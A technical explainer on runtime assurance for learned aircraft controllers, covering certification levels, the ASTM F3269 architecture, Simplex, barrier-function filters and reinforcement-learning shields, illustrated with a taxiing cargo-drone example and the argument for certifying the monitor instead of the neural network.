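# Runtime assurance for learned autonomous systems and the certification evidence it can replace

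## What certification asks for and how runtime assurance works in outline

Runtime assurance (RTA) is a way of keeping a machine safe while it operates. A simple, thoroughly checked function monitors a more capable one that engineers have not checked thoroughly, and overrides it when the machine gets close to a safety limit. The idea dates from the 1990s, when control engineers wanted to upgrade the controllers in running systems without completely trusting the new ones. Today the monitored function is often a learned component, meaning one produced by machine learning, such as a neural network that steers a vehicle or finds obstacles in a camera image.

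Certification is the process in which an aircraft's maker shows aviation regulators that the design is safe before they approve it. For software, this requires a large body of documents and test results, and developers cannot produce much of this evidence for a neural network. If a verified monitor can stop the network from doing harm, regulators could perhaps accept less evidence about the network itself. Engineers call this kind of allowance certification credit, and people in the field disagree about how much a monitor deserves.

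### How the worst failure sets the amount of evidence

The amount of evidence required depends on how bad a failure could be. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sorts failures of aircraft systems into five classes, from no safety effect to catastrophic. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA's guidance for large aeroplanes, defines a catastrophic failure as one that would cause two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane.

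For example, a learned controller might use images from a nose camera to steer an uncrewed cargo aircraft and set its speed as it taxis from its stand to the runway. The aircraft must stop before a painted line that marks the boundary of the area kept clear for other aircraft to land and take off. Nobody is on board, but the FAA also counts harm to other people, including ground crew, and its guidance covers taxiing as well as flight. If the aircraft crosses the line in front of a landing airliner, the worst outcome is a collision that kills many people, so an assessor would very likely class "fails to stop before the boundary" as catastrophic. The assessor might class the same failure as minor on an empty apron with nobody nearby.

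The class then determines the development assurance level (DAL), a grade from A to E. Engineers assign it using ARP4754B, a guideline for developing aircraft and their systems. They give a level first to the function (here, stopping before the line) and then to the pieces of software and electronics that carry it out. DO-178C sets out what each level means for software, and DO-254 does the same for electronic hardware.

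| DAL | Worst effect of a failure | Ceiling per flight hour | Code the tests must exercise under DO-178C | DO-178C objectives (number needing an independent check) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: multiple deaths | 10⁻⁹ | Every condition, with proof that it matters on its own | 71 (30) |
| B | Hazardous: large loss of safety margin, death or serious injury for a few people | 10⁻⁷ | Every decision, both ways | 69 (18) |
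| C | Major: significant loss of margin, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | Every statement | 62 (5) |
| D | Minor: slight loss of margin | 10⁻³ | No requirement | 26 (2) |
| E | No safety effect | None | No requirement | 0 |

The figure in the top row, one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, comes from rough arithmetic. The International Federation of Airworthiness starts from an objective of less than one accident in ten million hours from all systems together, and assumes that a typical large aircraft has about a hundred failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident. Dividing the total equally among them gives 10⁻⁹ per hour for each. European guidance has the same limit. Regulators require catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", which the training firm Sassofia (2024) puts at approximately 10⁻⁹ per hour.

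A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can demonstrate the figure by flying. For parts that wear out, engineers can reach it by multiplying probabilities. Two independent pumps that each fail once in 100,000 hours will both fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. This calculation depends on the pumps failing independently. The FAA treats failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent, and it does not allow any single failure to be catastrophic, however unlikely it is.

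A software design mistake is present in every copy from the first day and does damage whenever the right conditions occur, so there is no wear rate to measure and multiply, as there is for a pump. Regulators therefore ask for evidence about how the developers worked. The FAA calls this development assurance, meaning planned, systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that the developers have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation.

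If ordinary code, written to level A, did the stopping, the top requirement would be that the aircraft stops before the line. The developers would derive a more detailed requirement from it, such as that the software commands full braking when the aircraft is moving and the line is closer than a set distance. They would then write the code from that requirement and record the links in both directions. This record, called traceability, lets a reviewer find the code for any requirement and the requirement behind any line of code.

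They then write tests from the requirements and measure which parts of the code those tests exercised, which is called structural coverage. It mainly serves to expose code that no requirement-based test reached, which points to a missing test, a missing requirement, or a behaviour nobody asked for. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. The rule "moving and close" needs three cases: both true, only the first true, and only the second true. For many of the objectives, someone other than the author must do the checking.

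### Why a trained network fits badly

With a neural network, developers can still write the top requirement, but they do not write a rule for what a boundary line looks like in the rain at dusk. They collect pictures, label them, and use a training algorithm to adjust the network's weights (its internal numbers) until the outputs match the labels well enough.

In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, describe how this affects the usual evidence. The intended behaviour emerges from training instead of from written requirements, and a human cannot read the weights, so a reviewer cannot trace a given weight to the requirement it serves. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA report by Agogino, Brat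 and colleagues (2024), adds that the training data takes the place of the detailed requirements, and that for functions such as perception nobody can readily trace the general requirement down to that data.

Structural coverage can still be calculated for a neural network, but it no longer shows how thorough the testing was. In ordinary code, a test that takes one branch leaves the other untested. A typical network runs every input through the same layers of multiplication and addition, so each input exercises all the neurons to some degree. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that one picture is therefore enough for 100% coverage. Developers could pass the level A measurement this way without learning anything about whether the aircraft will stop.

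What happens between the test points is harder still. The property that matters is generalisation, the ability to perform as required on inputs that did not appear during development. Agogino and colleagues describe how developers assess it. In principle they want the generalisation gap:

generalisation gap = (average error on the inputs the network will meet in service) − (average error on the training data)

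Nobody knows the first term, so the developers estimate it from a separate set of test data. The estimate holds only as far as the test data resembles the real taxiways. It is also an average, whereas the safety requirement concerns the one approach on which the network misses the line. If a network handles 100,000 independent test pictures without an error, that supports an error rate below roughly 3 in 100,000, with 95% confidence. A camera running at thirty frames a second takes 100,000 pictures in under an hour, so an error rate just below that limit would still mean about three errors an hour.

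Bezzecchi and colleagues insist that a network's outputs are neither random nor unpredictable, and that it responds consistently to similar inputs. But it is hard to say ahead of time which inputs count as similar. A worn line with a puddle across it may look to a person like every other line and still fall outside what the training data covered. Researchers are working on formal methods for analysing networks, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is exploring these as a source of evidence, but no settled method does for a large vision network what traceability and coverage do for ordinary code.

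Industry's planned substitute is learning assurance, which means evidence about the learned component's data, training, generalisation and final implementation. SAE International and EUROCAE, the American and European standards bodies, are drafting a joint guideline for it. The first issue is limited to level C and below, and to networks that learn from labelled examples before deployment and then stay fixed, according to the committee's slides for an FAA meeting, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). Reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error, is left for a second issue. In August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, but the page for EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group responsible, now lists the document as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

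Regulators are moving at a similar pace. EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that it had not yet responded to the public comments in September 2026. Its June 2026 concept paper covers reinforcement learning and what it calls advanced automation, where a human may not be present. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept no learned items at the higher levels, A and B. The FAA works case by case and prefers to start small. It has agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to show compliance for a neural network that recommends cruising altitudes, a level D function whose advice the pilot can ignore.

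So a learned taxi controller at level A has no agreed route to approval based on evidence about the controller alone. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US transport department report, covers RTA as one way to reduce the risk, but still recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI.

### The parts of the architecture

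The usual reference for RTA in aviation is F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), from the American standards organisation ASTM. ASTM issued the first edition in 2017, and the 2021 edition remains active. Its committee wrote the practice with uncrewed aircraft in mind, but the practice also allows for use on crewed ones.

ASTM calls the untrusted part the complex function. This covers anything that has not gone through accepted aviation design assurance, including a learned component or a car part with no development records. The complex function normally has control. Four other parts surround it, and the designer must have enough evidence to call each of them "assured".

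The input manager rejects values that are missing or out of range, and checks that independent measurements agree with each other and with a known model of how the aircraft moves. For example, these checks would reveal a fault if the position receiver put the aircraft fifty metres further on than it was a second ago while the wheels were turning at walking pace. The rest of the architecture uses only data that has passed these checks or came from an assured source.

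The safety monitor compares the checked data with a limit. It can check the complex function's commands, the behaviour of the whole aircraft, or both. The switch connects exactly one source of commands to the aircraft at any moment, and only the monitor can change its setting. The recovery function is the alternative source, and its commands keep the aircraft safe, usually with less performance than the complex function offers. For example, it may only be able to stop the aircraft. If there are several recovery functions, the monitor needs a fixed order of priority among them. The monitor, switching logic and recovery functions together form the runtime assurance manager, which has authority over the learned component.

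An RTA system has two limits. The outer limit, which ASTM calls the predefined bounds, is the edge of what is safe. If the aircraft crosses it for any reason, the RTA system has failed. The inner limit is the trigger threshold, where the monitor intervenes. The designer has to set it far enough inside the outer limit for the recovery to succeed. For the taxiing aircraft, the outer limit is the painted line, and the trigger threshold is before the line at a distance that depends on speed, braking and delays.

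Here is an example of an intervention, with illustrative numbers. The aircraft is rolling at 10 metres per second, and at that speed the trigger threshold is 40 metres before the line. It has been raining, the paint is worn, and the network has not detected the line, so it keeps commanding 10 metres per second.

The position receiver and the wheel sensors send their readings to the input manager, which confirms that they are recent, in range and consistent with each other, and passes them on. The monitor compares the position with the surveyed location of the line and calculates a distance of 39 metres. That is inside the threshold, so the monitor selects the recovery function, in this case full braking. The switch disconnects the network's speed command and connects the braking command. These steps take half a second, during which the aircraft covers 5 metres. The brakes then slow it at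 2 metres per second squared, and it stops after another 25 metres, 9 metres short of the line.

The monitor used only a position, a speed and a map. It did not use the camera image or rely on an explanation of why the network went wrong. RTA is appealing mainly because an engineer can specify such a monitor in a few requirements, trace them to code and test the code in the ordinary way.

Once the aircraft is stationary, it needs hardly any distance to stop, so a threshold that varies with speed would place it back in the normal region, and the monitor could return control to the network. But the network still has not found the line, so the aircraft would start rolling, the monitor would brake again, and the aircraft would creep towards the runway in jerks. ASTM calls this kind of rapid switching chattering and tells designers to prevent it. Here they might hold the brakes until a remote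 operator releases them. The practice allows either a return to the complex function or continued safe operation under the recovery function. It also describes the case in which the recovery function cannot keep the aircraft inside the outer limit.

The protection extends only as far as the designers can show that the parts work. ASTM makes this precise with RTA coverage. For each recovery function, the designers work out the set of operating conditions in which they can assure that it keeps the aircraft safe. For each monitor, they work out the set in which it can detect misbehaviour. Then they combine them:

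RTA coverage = (all the recovery functions' sets together) ∩ (all the monitors' sets together)

The symbol ∩ means the conditions that lie in both. Suppose the designers have shown that full braking works on dry and wet concrete but have shown nothing about ice. Icy taxiways then fall outside the coverage, even if the monitor measures distance well there. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues worked on the second edition and describe it in *ASTM F3269*. They say the designer can either fill such a gap with a new monitor or recovery function or forbid operation there. They also say the monitor must trigger a recovery function suited to the situation, a requirement the formula leaves out, so having one of each on board is not enough.

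The same arrangement is already used in aircraft without any machine learning. The US Air Force has fitted F-16s with an automatic system that takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, pulls it clear and returns control to the pilot. ASTM uses ground collision avoidance as its worked example, and in the crewed version the pilot is the unassured complex function. ASTM acknowledges that pilots are licensed, but a licence does not fully cover the ways people fail.

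### Three views of what the architecture can replace

F3269 can be read in more than one way on how far RTA can replace design-time assurance. In one place it presents RTA as "an alternative to design-time assurance", with benefits that include using parts that have no development records and upgrading the complex function after certification with little new approval work. Elsewhere it describes using RTA either instead of design-time assurance or in combination with it, and warns designers not to use RTA to make up for a poorly designed complex function.

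RTA's supporters hold that an assured runtime assurance manager can replace most of the development evidence about the learned component. Others hold that the monitor only adds to that evidence. Current European practice is consistent with this second view, since Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA allows no reduction in evidence merely because a learned component sits inside a larger system. A third view is that the evidence required should depend on the risk of the operation. A cargo drone that flies over unpopulated land and ends its flight if it leaves a set area, like the German Aerospace Center's design described by Nagarajan and colleagues, would then need less evidence than an aircraft taxiing towards a busy runway.

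## How a monitor decides when to take over

In the taxiing example, the monitor applied the brakes 40 metres before the line, a distance picked for illustration. A designer has to calculate the distance so that the aircraft has enough room to stop but the monitor doesn't brake during approaches that were going well.

The oldest method, Simplex, switches to a trusted controller at a boundary that engineers calculate in advance. Later designs simulate a recovery before every command, adjust the command instead of switching controllers, or remove unsafe actions from those a learning agent may choose.

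### Simplex and the recoverable set

Runtime assurance began with Simplex, an upgrade method from the 1990s that uses a simple, trusted controller as its recovery function. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) demonstrated it in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* on a process that deposits thin films in semiconductor manufacturing.

Lui Sha published the general principle in 2001 as "using simplicity to control complexity". In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008), Sha explains it with a sorting example. Suppose engineers can prove that a slow program sorts correctly but cannot prove it for a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any, and a verified routine then checks that the result is in order. If the order is wrong or the fast program runs out of time, the slow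 program sorts the items instead, so the output is always correct and usually quick.

Machines that move are harder to monitor, because it may be impossible to tell whether a single steering command is "correct". Sha proposes judging the state that the command leads to. If the simple controller could still recover the machine from that state, the monitor allows the command, even if it looks odd. Sha's example from airline service is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal flight controller and a secondary one based on control laws from the 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of states that the secondary one can handle.

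*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) still proposes a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use large language and vision models.

A recovery function's recoverable set is the set of states from which it can still keep the system safe. This set is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car still satisfies the safety rule because it has not hit anything, but no controller can stop it in time. A monitor that waited until the rule failed, or until just before, would take over too late to prevent the crash.

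*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) defines the recoverable set as the largest set of states that contains no unsafe state and that the system cannot leave while the recovery function is in control. The paper's example is a rover whose recovery function only brakes. From speed v, with maximum deceleration a, the rover needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, so its recoverable set consists of all states in which the nearest obstacle is further away than that.

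The same formula applies to the taxiing aircraft, with two additions. The aircraft keeps rolling at full speed during the delay before the brakes bite, and its position reading may be wrong:

trigger distance = v²/(2a) + v × delay + position error

Take dry concrete, braking at 2.5 m/s², a delay of 0.4 seconds and a position error of up to 3 metres. At 10 m/s the trigger distance is 20 + 4 + 3 = 27 metres. At 15 m/s it is 45 + 6 + 3 = 54 metres, so half as much speed again doubles the distance. A monitor with one fixed threshold would need to set it at 54 metres to cover both speeds, and it would then stop the slower aircraft 27 metres too early. (The fixed 3 metres stands in for all sensing error, which in practice is rarely so well behaved.)

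The delay must include the wait for the monitor's next check. At ten checks a second, an aircraft moving at 10 m/s travels a metre between checks. Phan and colleagues list three ways to allow for this. Designers can shrink the recoverable set by the furthest the state could move in one step. The monitor can instead simulate one step ahead and check whether the system leaves the set. If the model includes uncertainty, the monitor can calculate every state the system might reach in that step and intervene if any lies outside the set.

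Few systems have a formula as short as the one for braking. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's set of slides on Sha's 2001 article, describes the method for systems with many interacting quantities. The limits on speed, temperature, angle and so on form a many-sided shape in the space of possible states. The designers find the largest ellipsoid within that shape for which any state that starts inside stays inside and moves towards the target under the simple controller. They prove this with a Lyapunov function, which works like a measure of energy that the controller always reduces. The edge of the ellipsoid becomes the trigger threshold.

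An ellipsoid cannot fill the corners of a many-sided shape, so this monitor will sometimes intervene when a recovery was still possible. The method also needs linear or piecewise linear equations. Where engineers have no precise model, as in some chemical plants, they may have to find the boundary by experiment.

Designers also have to limit needless interventions, and for the F-16's ground collision system they measured what pilots would tolerate. In a 1995 study, according to Hobbs and colleagues, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and triggered a recovery when they felt they had to. The designers concluded that a takeover is acceptable if it comes less than 1.5 seconds before the point at which a recovery would just scrape the ground. The taxiing aircraft would meet this standard, because at 10 m/s its 27-metre threshold comes only 0.3 seconds before the last useful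 moment to trigger, which is at 24 metres with its delay included.

### Checking a recovery before every command

In classic Simplex, engineers must prove before the system runs that the recovery function works from every state in the recoverable set. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement. Their recovery planner can be a neural network or an optimisation program that nobody has verified, because the monitor checks each recovery plan just before relying on it. The cycle runs like this:

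1. The learned component proposes a command for the next step.
2. The recovery planner builds a plan that starts with that command and then brings the system to safety.
3. The monitor simulates the whole plan. It accepts the plan only if every state along the way is safe and the final state can stay safe indefinitely, for example because the vehicle has stopped.
4. If the monitor accepts the plan, it stores it in place of the old one. If it rejects the plan, or the check takes too long, it keeps the old one.
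5. The system carries out the first command of the stored plan and drops that command from the store.

This taxiway example leaves out delay and position error and uses steps of 0.1 seconds. At 21.5 metres from the line, the network proposes another step at 10 m/s, and the planner adds full braking afterwards. The step takes 1 metre and the braking 20, so the plan ends half a metre short of the line. The monitor stores the plan, and the aircraft takes the step. At 20.5 metres, the network proposes another step at 10 m/s. The new plan would also need 21 metres, so the monitor rejects it and continues with the stored plan, whose next command is full braking. The aircraft stops half a metre short of the line, as the monitor's simulation predicted one step earlier.

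The safety proof is an induction. The system starts with a safe plan in the store, the monitor replaces a safe plan only with another safe plan, and every command comes from the store, so the system is safe whatever the learned component and the recovery planner do, provided the monitor is correct. A monitor could meet this safety guarantee by rejecting everything, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a companion result, which they call transparency. If the learned component's commands always leave a way to recover, and the planner and the monitor both always find it, the learned component keeps control throughout.

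They tested the Black-Box monitor on simulated F-16s flying towards the centre of a circle. The recovery planner used neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, and ran them for several aircraft at once, although most analysis of the system had covered only two. With three aircraft and no monitor, two came within 175 feet of each other, where anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. With the monitor set to require 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet for three aircraft and 1,500.5 feet for fifteen. With four aircraft, both versions were safe, but the networks alone kept the aircraft 5,342 feet apart, while the monitored version let them come within 1,600 feet, so the monitored aircraft stayed much closer to their intended straight lines.

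All of this depends on the monitor finishing its simulation in time. For seven robots moving in a plane, calculating every reachable position under small disturbances took about 2 milliseconds on a laptop. The F-16 model needs far more computation, and ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. With a new manoeuvre chosen every two seconds, one processor simulating fifteen aircraft in turn could look only about seven seconds ahead. Faster code or more processors would help. A late answer is not dangerous, because the stored plan takes over, but it does cause a needless intervention.

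### Trimming the command with a barrier function

A safety filter leaves the learned component connected. It passes safe commands through and changes unsafe ones as little as possible. The most common kind uses a control barrier function, usually written h, which measures the remaining safety margin. The function is positive inside the safe region and zero at the edge.

For the taxiing aircraft, again ignoring delay and position error, a suitable function is

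h = d − v²/(2a)

where d is the distance to the line. This is the distance that would be left over if the aircraft braked fully from now on. The filter then enforces the condition

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The margin may shrink by at most a fraction α of its current size per second. With α = 0.5, a margin of 40 metres may shrink at up to 20 metres per second, a margin of 2 metres at up to 1 metre per second, and a margin of zero not at all.

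To turn this into a limit on the command, let u be the acceleration that the network requests. The distance falls at the rate v, and the speed changes at the rate u, so

dh/dt = −v − (v/a)u

Putting this into the condition gives −v − (v/a)u ≥ −αh, and solving for u gives

u ≤ a(αh/v − 1)

At v = 10 m/s, a = 2.5 m/s² and α = 0.5, the limit works out as follows.

| Distance to the line | Margin h | Highest acceleration allowed | In practice |
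|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 40 m | +2.5 m/s² | The network may speed up |
| 30 m | 10 m | −1.25 m/s² | The aircraft must brake at half strength or more |
| 20 m | 0 m | −2.5 m/s² | The aircraft must brake fully |

The limit passes through zero at 40 metres, where the filter starts to slow an aircraft that the network is holding at 10 m/s. The filter then brakes gradually harder. In a calculation of the approach using small time steps, the braking peaks at about 1.9 m/s², and the aircraft then nears the line ever more slowly. The network can still steer throughout, and it can brake harder than the filter requires.

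According to Hobbs and colleagues, the designer of such a filter must prove that commands satisfying the condition keep the system inside the safe region, and that at least one such command exists for every state in that region. In the taxi example, full braking always satisfies the condition, because the limit never falls below full braking while h is zero or more. A poor choice of h can stop the filter from working. If the designer used the plain distance, h = d, its rate of change would be −v, which does not contain the acceleration, so the filter would have nothing to adjust.

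When there are several commands and several limits, the computer finds the permitted command closest to the requested one by solving a small optimisation problem at every step, because no single formula gives the answer. Mehmood and colleagues object that this problem may have no solution at some step, which would leave the system unprotected. Hobbs and colleagues accept this objection enough to advise designers to keep a backup controller for that case.

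### Shields for learning agents

A reinforcement learning agent is bound to try unsafe actions during training. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) place a shield between the agent and its environment, both during and after training. They compute the shield in advance from a formal safety rule and a simplified model of the environment, called an abstraction.

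The computation treats safety as a game. The environment makes any move that the abstraction allows, the agent replies with an action, and the agent loses if the rule is ever broken. The winning region is the set of states from which the agent can avoid ever losing, whatever the environment does. The shield permits only actions that are certain to lead to a state in that region.

In a small grid example, the taxiing aircraft has some number of free cells between it and the line, and a speed of 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step. At each step the agent raises the speed by one, lowers it by one or leaves it unchanged, and the aircraft then moves forward that many cells. It loses if the move takes more cells than are free.

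The computer first finds the states from which every action crosses the line at once. At speed 2 with no cells left, even slowing down moves the aircraft one cell too far. The same happens at speed 3 with no cells or one cell left. The computer removes these three states and then looks for states from which every action leads to a loss or to a removed state. Speed 3 with two cells left is one of them, because slowing down lands the aircraft exactly at the line with speed 2. A further pass finds nothing more to remove, so everything that remains is the winning region. At speed 2, the shield then permits these actions:

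| Free cells ahead | Speed up | Hold | Slow down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3, 4 or 5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | Yes |
| 1 | No | No | Yes |

With two cells left, holding speed would not cross the line, but the shield blocks it because the aircraft could not then avoid crossing on the next step.

The aircraft in this grid has no opponent, but in an example by Alshiekh and colleagues, the environment controls, within limits, how fast water flows into and out of a 100-litre tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, up to 1 litre a second flows out, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The resulting game has 602 states. The shield refuses to open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would add 6 litres and could take the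 level to the limit.

A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, or replace an unsafe choice afterward. With a list, the agent never proposes an unsafe action. Replacement works with an agent that is already trained, and the agent needs no information about the shield.

When a monitor replaces an unsafe action during training, the agent can learn from either the safe substitute or its own rejected proposal. Phan and colleagues compared these options using two learning algorithms that balanced a simulated pendulum. Some agents trained on the substitutes, and others trained on their own unsafe proposals, with a large penalty attached. When tested from the same 1,000 starting positions, agents trained on the substitutes proposed unrecoverable actions in every run, and the penalised agents never did. Penalising unsafe proposals clearly worked better here, but 1,000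 runs cannot prove that an agent will never make one, and Alshiekh and colleagues say that the shield has to stay on after training with either method.

### Comparing switching with filtering

Hobbs and colleagues ran switching and barrier-function designs on the same simulated vehicle moving towards an obstacle. The barrier filters intervened more gradually and kept the vehicle slightly further from the limit because they started to act earlier. In the taxi example, with the aircraft at a steady speed v, the filter starts to act v/α metres before the point where full braking becomes necessary. That is 20 metres early with α = 0.5 and 5 metres early with α = 2, which also makes the response more abrupt.

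The filter delays the aircraft only slightly. If both aircraft start 40 metres from the line at 10 m/s, with no delay or error, the one with switching rolls on for two seconds, brakes fully for four and stops at the line. After the same six seconds, the filtered aircraft is about 1.4 metres short of the line and still rolling at about 1.4 m/s.

The bigger source of conservatism, which affects every design, is the designers' limited knowledge of the safe region. A recoverable set is specific to one recovery function. If that function can only brake, the set excludes every state from which the aircraft could avoid a collision only by steering. A barrier filter or a shield can use any available action, so its safe region can in principle be larger, but only if the designers can calculate it. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, call the limited performance of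 safety monitors a major bottleneck. They cite an earlier design for cars whose only override was a full stop, and which could slow the car substantially even when the learned component had no fault. Their own design sends the violated limits back to the learned planner for another attempt before overriding it.

The methods differ widely in how much computation they need. A switch with a boundary worked out in advance needs little more than one comparison per step. A barrier filter needs derivatives and, usually, the small optimisation problem. Simulating a recovery at every step takes still more computation, but it works for large systems for which nobody can work out a boundary beforehand. Shields do nearly all of their computing in advance, but size is a difficulty, since six quantities with ten possible values each already make a million states. The plain switch is also easier to certify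 because its logic is short. Hobbs and colleagues note that ASTM wrote the first edition of F3269 around Simplex, and that the second edition made room for filters.

Each of these guarantees also depends on a model of how the system moves. A switching design uses the model to find its boundary, which mainly requires predicting what happens under the recovery function. A barrier filter needs a model of how every command it might let through changes the margin, and its usual form requires the command to enter the equations of motion linearly. A shield's abstraction has to include everything the environment can do. Alshiekh and colleagues build this condition into the game by counting it as won if the environment does something the abstraction rules out, after which the shield guarantees nothing.

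A single wrong number in the model can cause a failure. Suppose the designers assumed braking of 2.5 m/s², but a wet surface allows only 2. The switching aircraft triggers at 27 metres, rolls 4 metres during the delay and needs 25 more to stop, so it ends up 2 metres past the line even with a perfect position reading. Ignoring delay, the filtered aircraft would stop in time because it never needed to brake harder than 1.9 m/s². But that is only because it happened to start braking early, and a switch set at 40 metres would also have stopped the aircraft in time.

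Designers can include disturbances in the model and require the safety condition to hold for the worst of them, which requires a larger margin. Damage is harder to allow for because it can change the equations themselves. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn that the original Simplex design may no longer work after a physical failure, and propose a version meant to handle physical and software failures together.

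### Chattering and the return of control

Chattering, the rapid switching back and forth between controllers, can start even before the aircraft has stopped. Suppose the brakes slow the taxiing aircraft at 3 m/s², which is better than the designers assumed. The monitor triggers at 27 metres as before. By the time the aircraft has slowed to about 5.6 m/s, it is nearly 12 metres from the line, slightly more than the trigger distance for that speed. The monitor therefore returns control to the network, then takes it back moments later. Hobbs and colleagues note that such switching can wear out actuators, interrupt other equipment and make the ride unpleasant.

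Barrier filters mostly avoid the problem because the limit on the command changes smoothly. For switches, the standard solution is hysteresis, which makes the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for taking it. For example, the monitor might return control only when the aircraft is at least 15 metres outside the trigger distance for its current speed. In the case above, the aircraft would be far from meeting this condition at 5.6 m/s. The brakes would stay on, and it would stop about 6 metres from the line, where returning control requires a distance of 18 metres.

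According to Phan and colleagues, the recovery function in traditional Simplex never returned control once it had it. They propose two rules for returning control. One requires a minimum distance from the switching boundary, as in the example. Under the other, the monitor simulates the system with the learned component back in control, and returns control only if the simulation shows no new takeover within a set time. In their experiments, the exact distance or time made little difference. Neither choice affects safety, because the monitor can always take over again.

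Hobbs and colleagues call a design latched if it keeps the recovery function active until a separate release condition is met. The F-16 system stays latched briefly, until the aircraft is on a course clear of the ground. In other designs, a person has to look at the problem and hand control back, like the remote operator who releases the taxiing aircraft's brakes.

### When several monitors disagree

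An aircraft can face more than one danger, and the monitor for each may require a different manoeuvre. NASA has worked on this problem with its Expandable Variable-Autonomy Architecture (EVAA), a runtime assurance design with many monitors. Hook and Skoog report in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17* that ASTM set up its working group on F3269 to capture the EVAA concept. The test aircraft is uncrewed and has a wingspan of about 4.5 metres.

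EVAA has separate functions for avoiding the ground, avoiding other aircraft, staying inside a permitted area (a geofence) and making a forced landing. Hook and Skoog prefer this to one large monitor because several simple systems are more robust and easier to verify than a complex one. When the aircraft is about to break a limit, the relevant monitor reports this and the consequence, and requests a manoeuvre. A component called the Moral Compass selects the request with the highest consequence, and another component translates it into commands for the autopilot. People set the ranking rules in advance, putting human life before the vehicle and the vehicle before the mission.

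On the taxiway, for instance, a brake-temperature monitor might request lighter braking to save the wheels while the boundary monitor requests full braking. Ignoring the first request could at worst damage the aircraft, but ignoring the second could kill everyone on board, so EVAA's rules would select full braking. The rules rank dangers by severity and seem to account for likelihood only in that a monitor makes no request until its own limit is close.

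EVAA also has an integrity manager, which checks the system's health and the consistency of its data. If that integrity degrades, a second switch allows the safety monitors to keep working in an emergency. Other checks need to prevent a takeover. The F-16 system must not start a recovery during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. Its requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to interfere and to prevent collisions. Collision prevention came last even though it is the system's purpose, and Hobbs and colleagues say this order proved critical to the system's acceptance.

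Separate monitors move part of the verification work to the component that chooses between them, and they can produce a worse result than one system that considers all the dangers together. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and leave its geofence. EVAA deals with the most critical danger first, as a human pilot would, so it may cross the geofence to avoid the ground. An integrated system could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both. The US military's combined system for ground and mid-air collisions takes this approach, ruling out any escape from another aircraft that would end in the ground, but the integration adds a lot of cost and time. A designer who keeps the monitors separate cannot assume that the aircraft will always stay within the geofence. If people live on the other side, the RTA coverage has to exclude places where both dangers could arise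 at once.

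## The case for assuring the monitor instead of the learned component

If a monitor and a recovery function can keep an aircraft safe whatever a neural network commands, the network may not need level A evidence as well. Hook, Clark and colleagues (2016), from the FAA, NASA, the US Air Force and the University of Tulsa, reasoned this way about autopilots for light aircraft in *Certification strategies using run-time safety assurance for part 23 autopilot systems*. They proposed to "transfer the authority and certification burden" to a simpler system that monitors the autopilot. Nagarajan and colleagues, who include engineers from the FAA and Boeing, apply the same reasoning to machine learning, and so do Hobbs and colleagues at the Air Force Research Laboratory and Georgia Tech.

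Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Certification is there to prevent harm, and harm comes from what the whole aircraft does.
2. The monitor and the recovery function keep the whole aircraft within safe limits, whatever the learned component commands.
3. The monitor, the switch and the recovery function are simple enough for engineers to assure by ordinary methods, at the level the hazard calls for.
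4. Therefore the learned component does not have to meet that level itself.

### The reasoning behind the premises

Conventional certification assumes that each piece of software or hardware contributes independently to safety, so each piece gets its own level. Nagarajan and colleagues start from the operation instead. They warn against treating RTA as a way to certify complex flight controllers, because it makes the operation safe while the controller inside it remains uncertified.

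In the taxiing example, the catastrophic failure was failing to stop before the boundary. Missing a painted line is not catastrophic in itself. If the network missed the line on every approach and the recovery function stopped the aircraft every time, the aircraft would be frustrating to operate, but nobody would get hurt.

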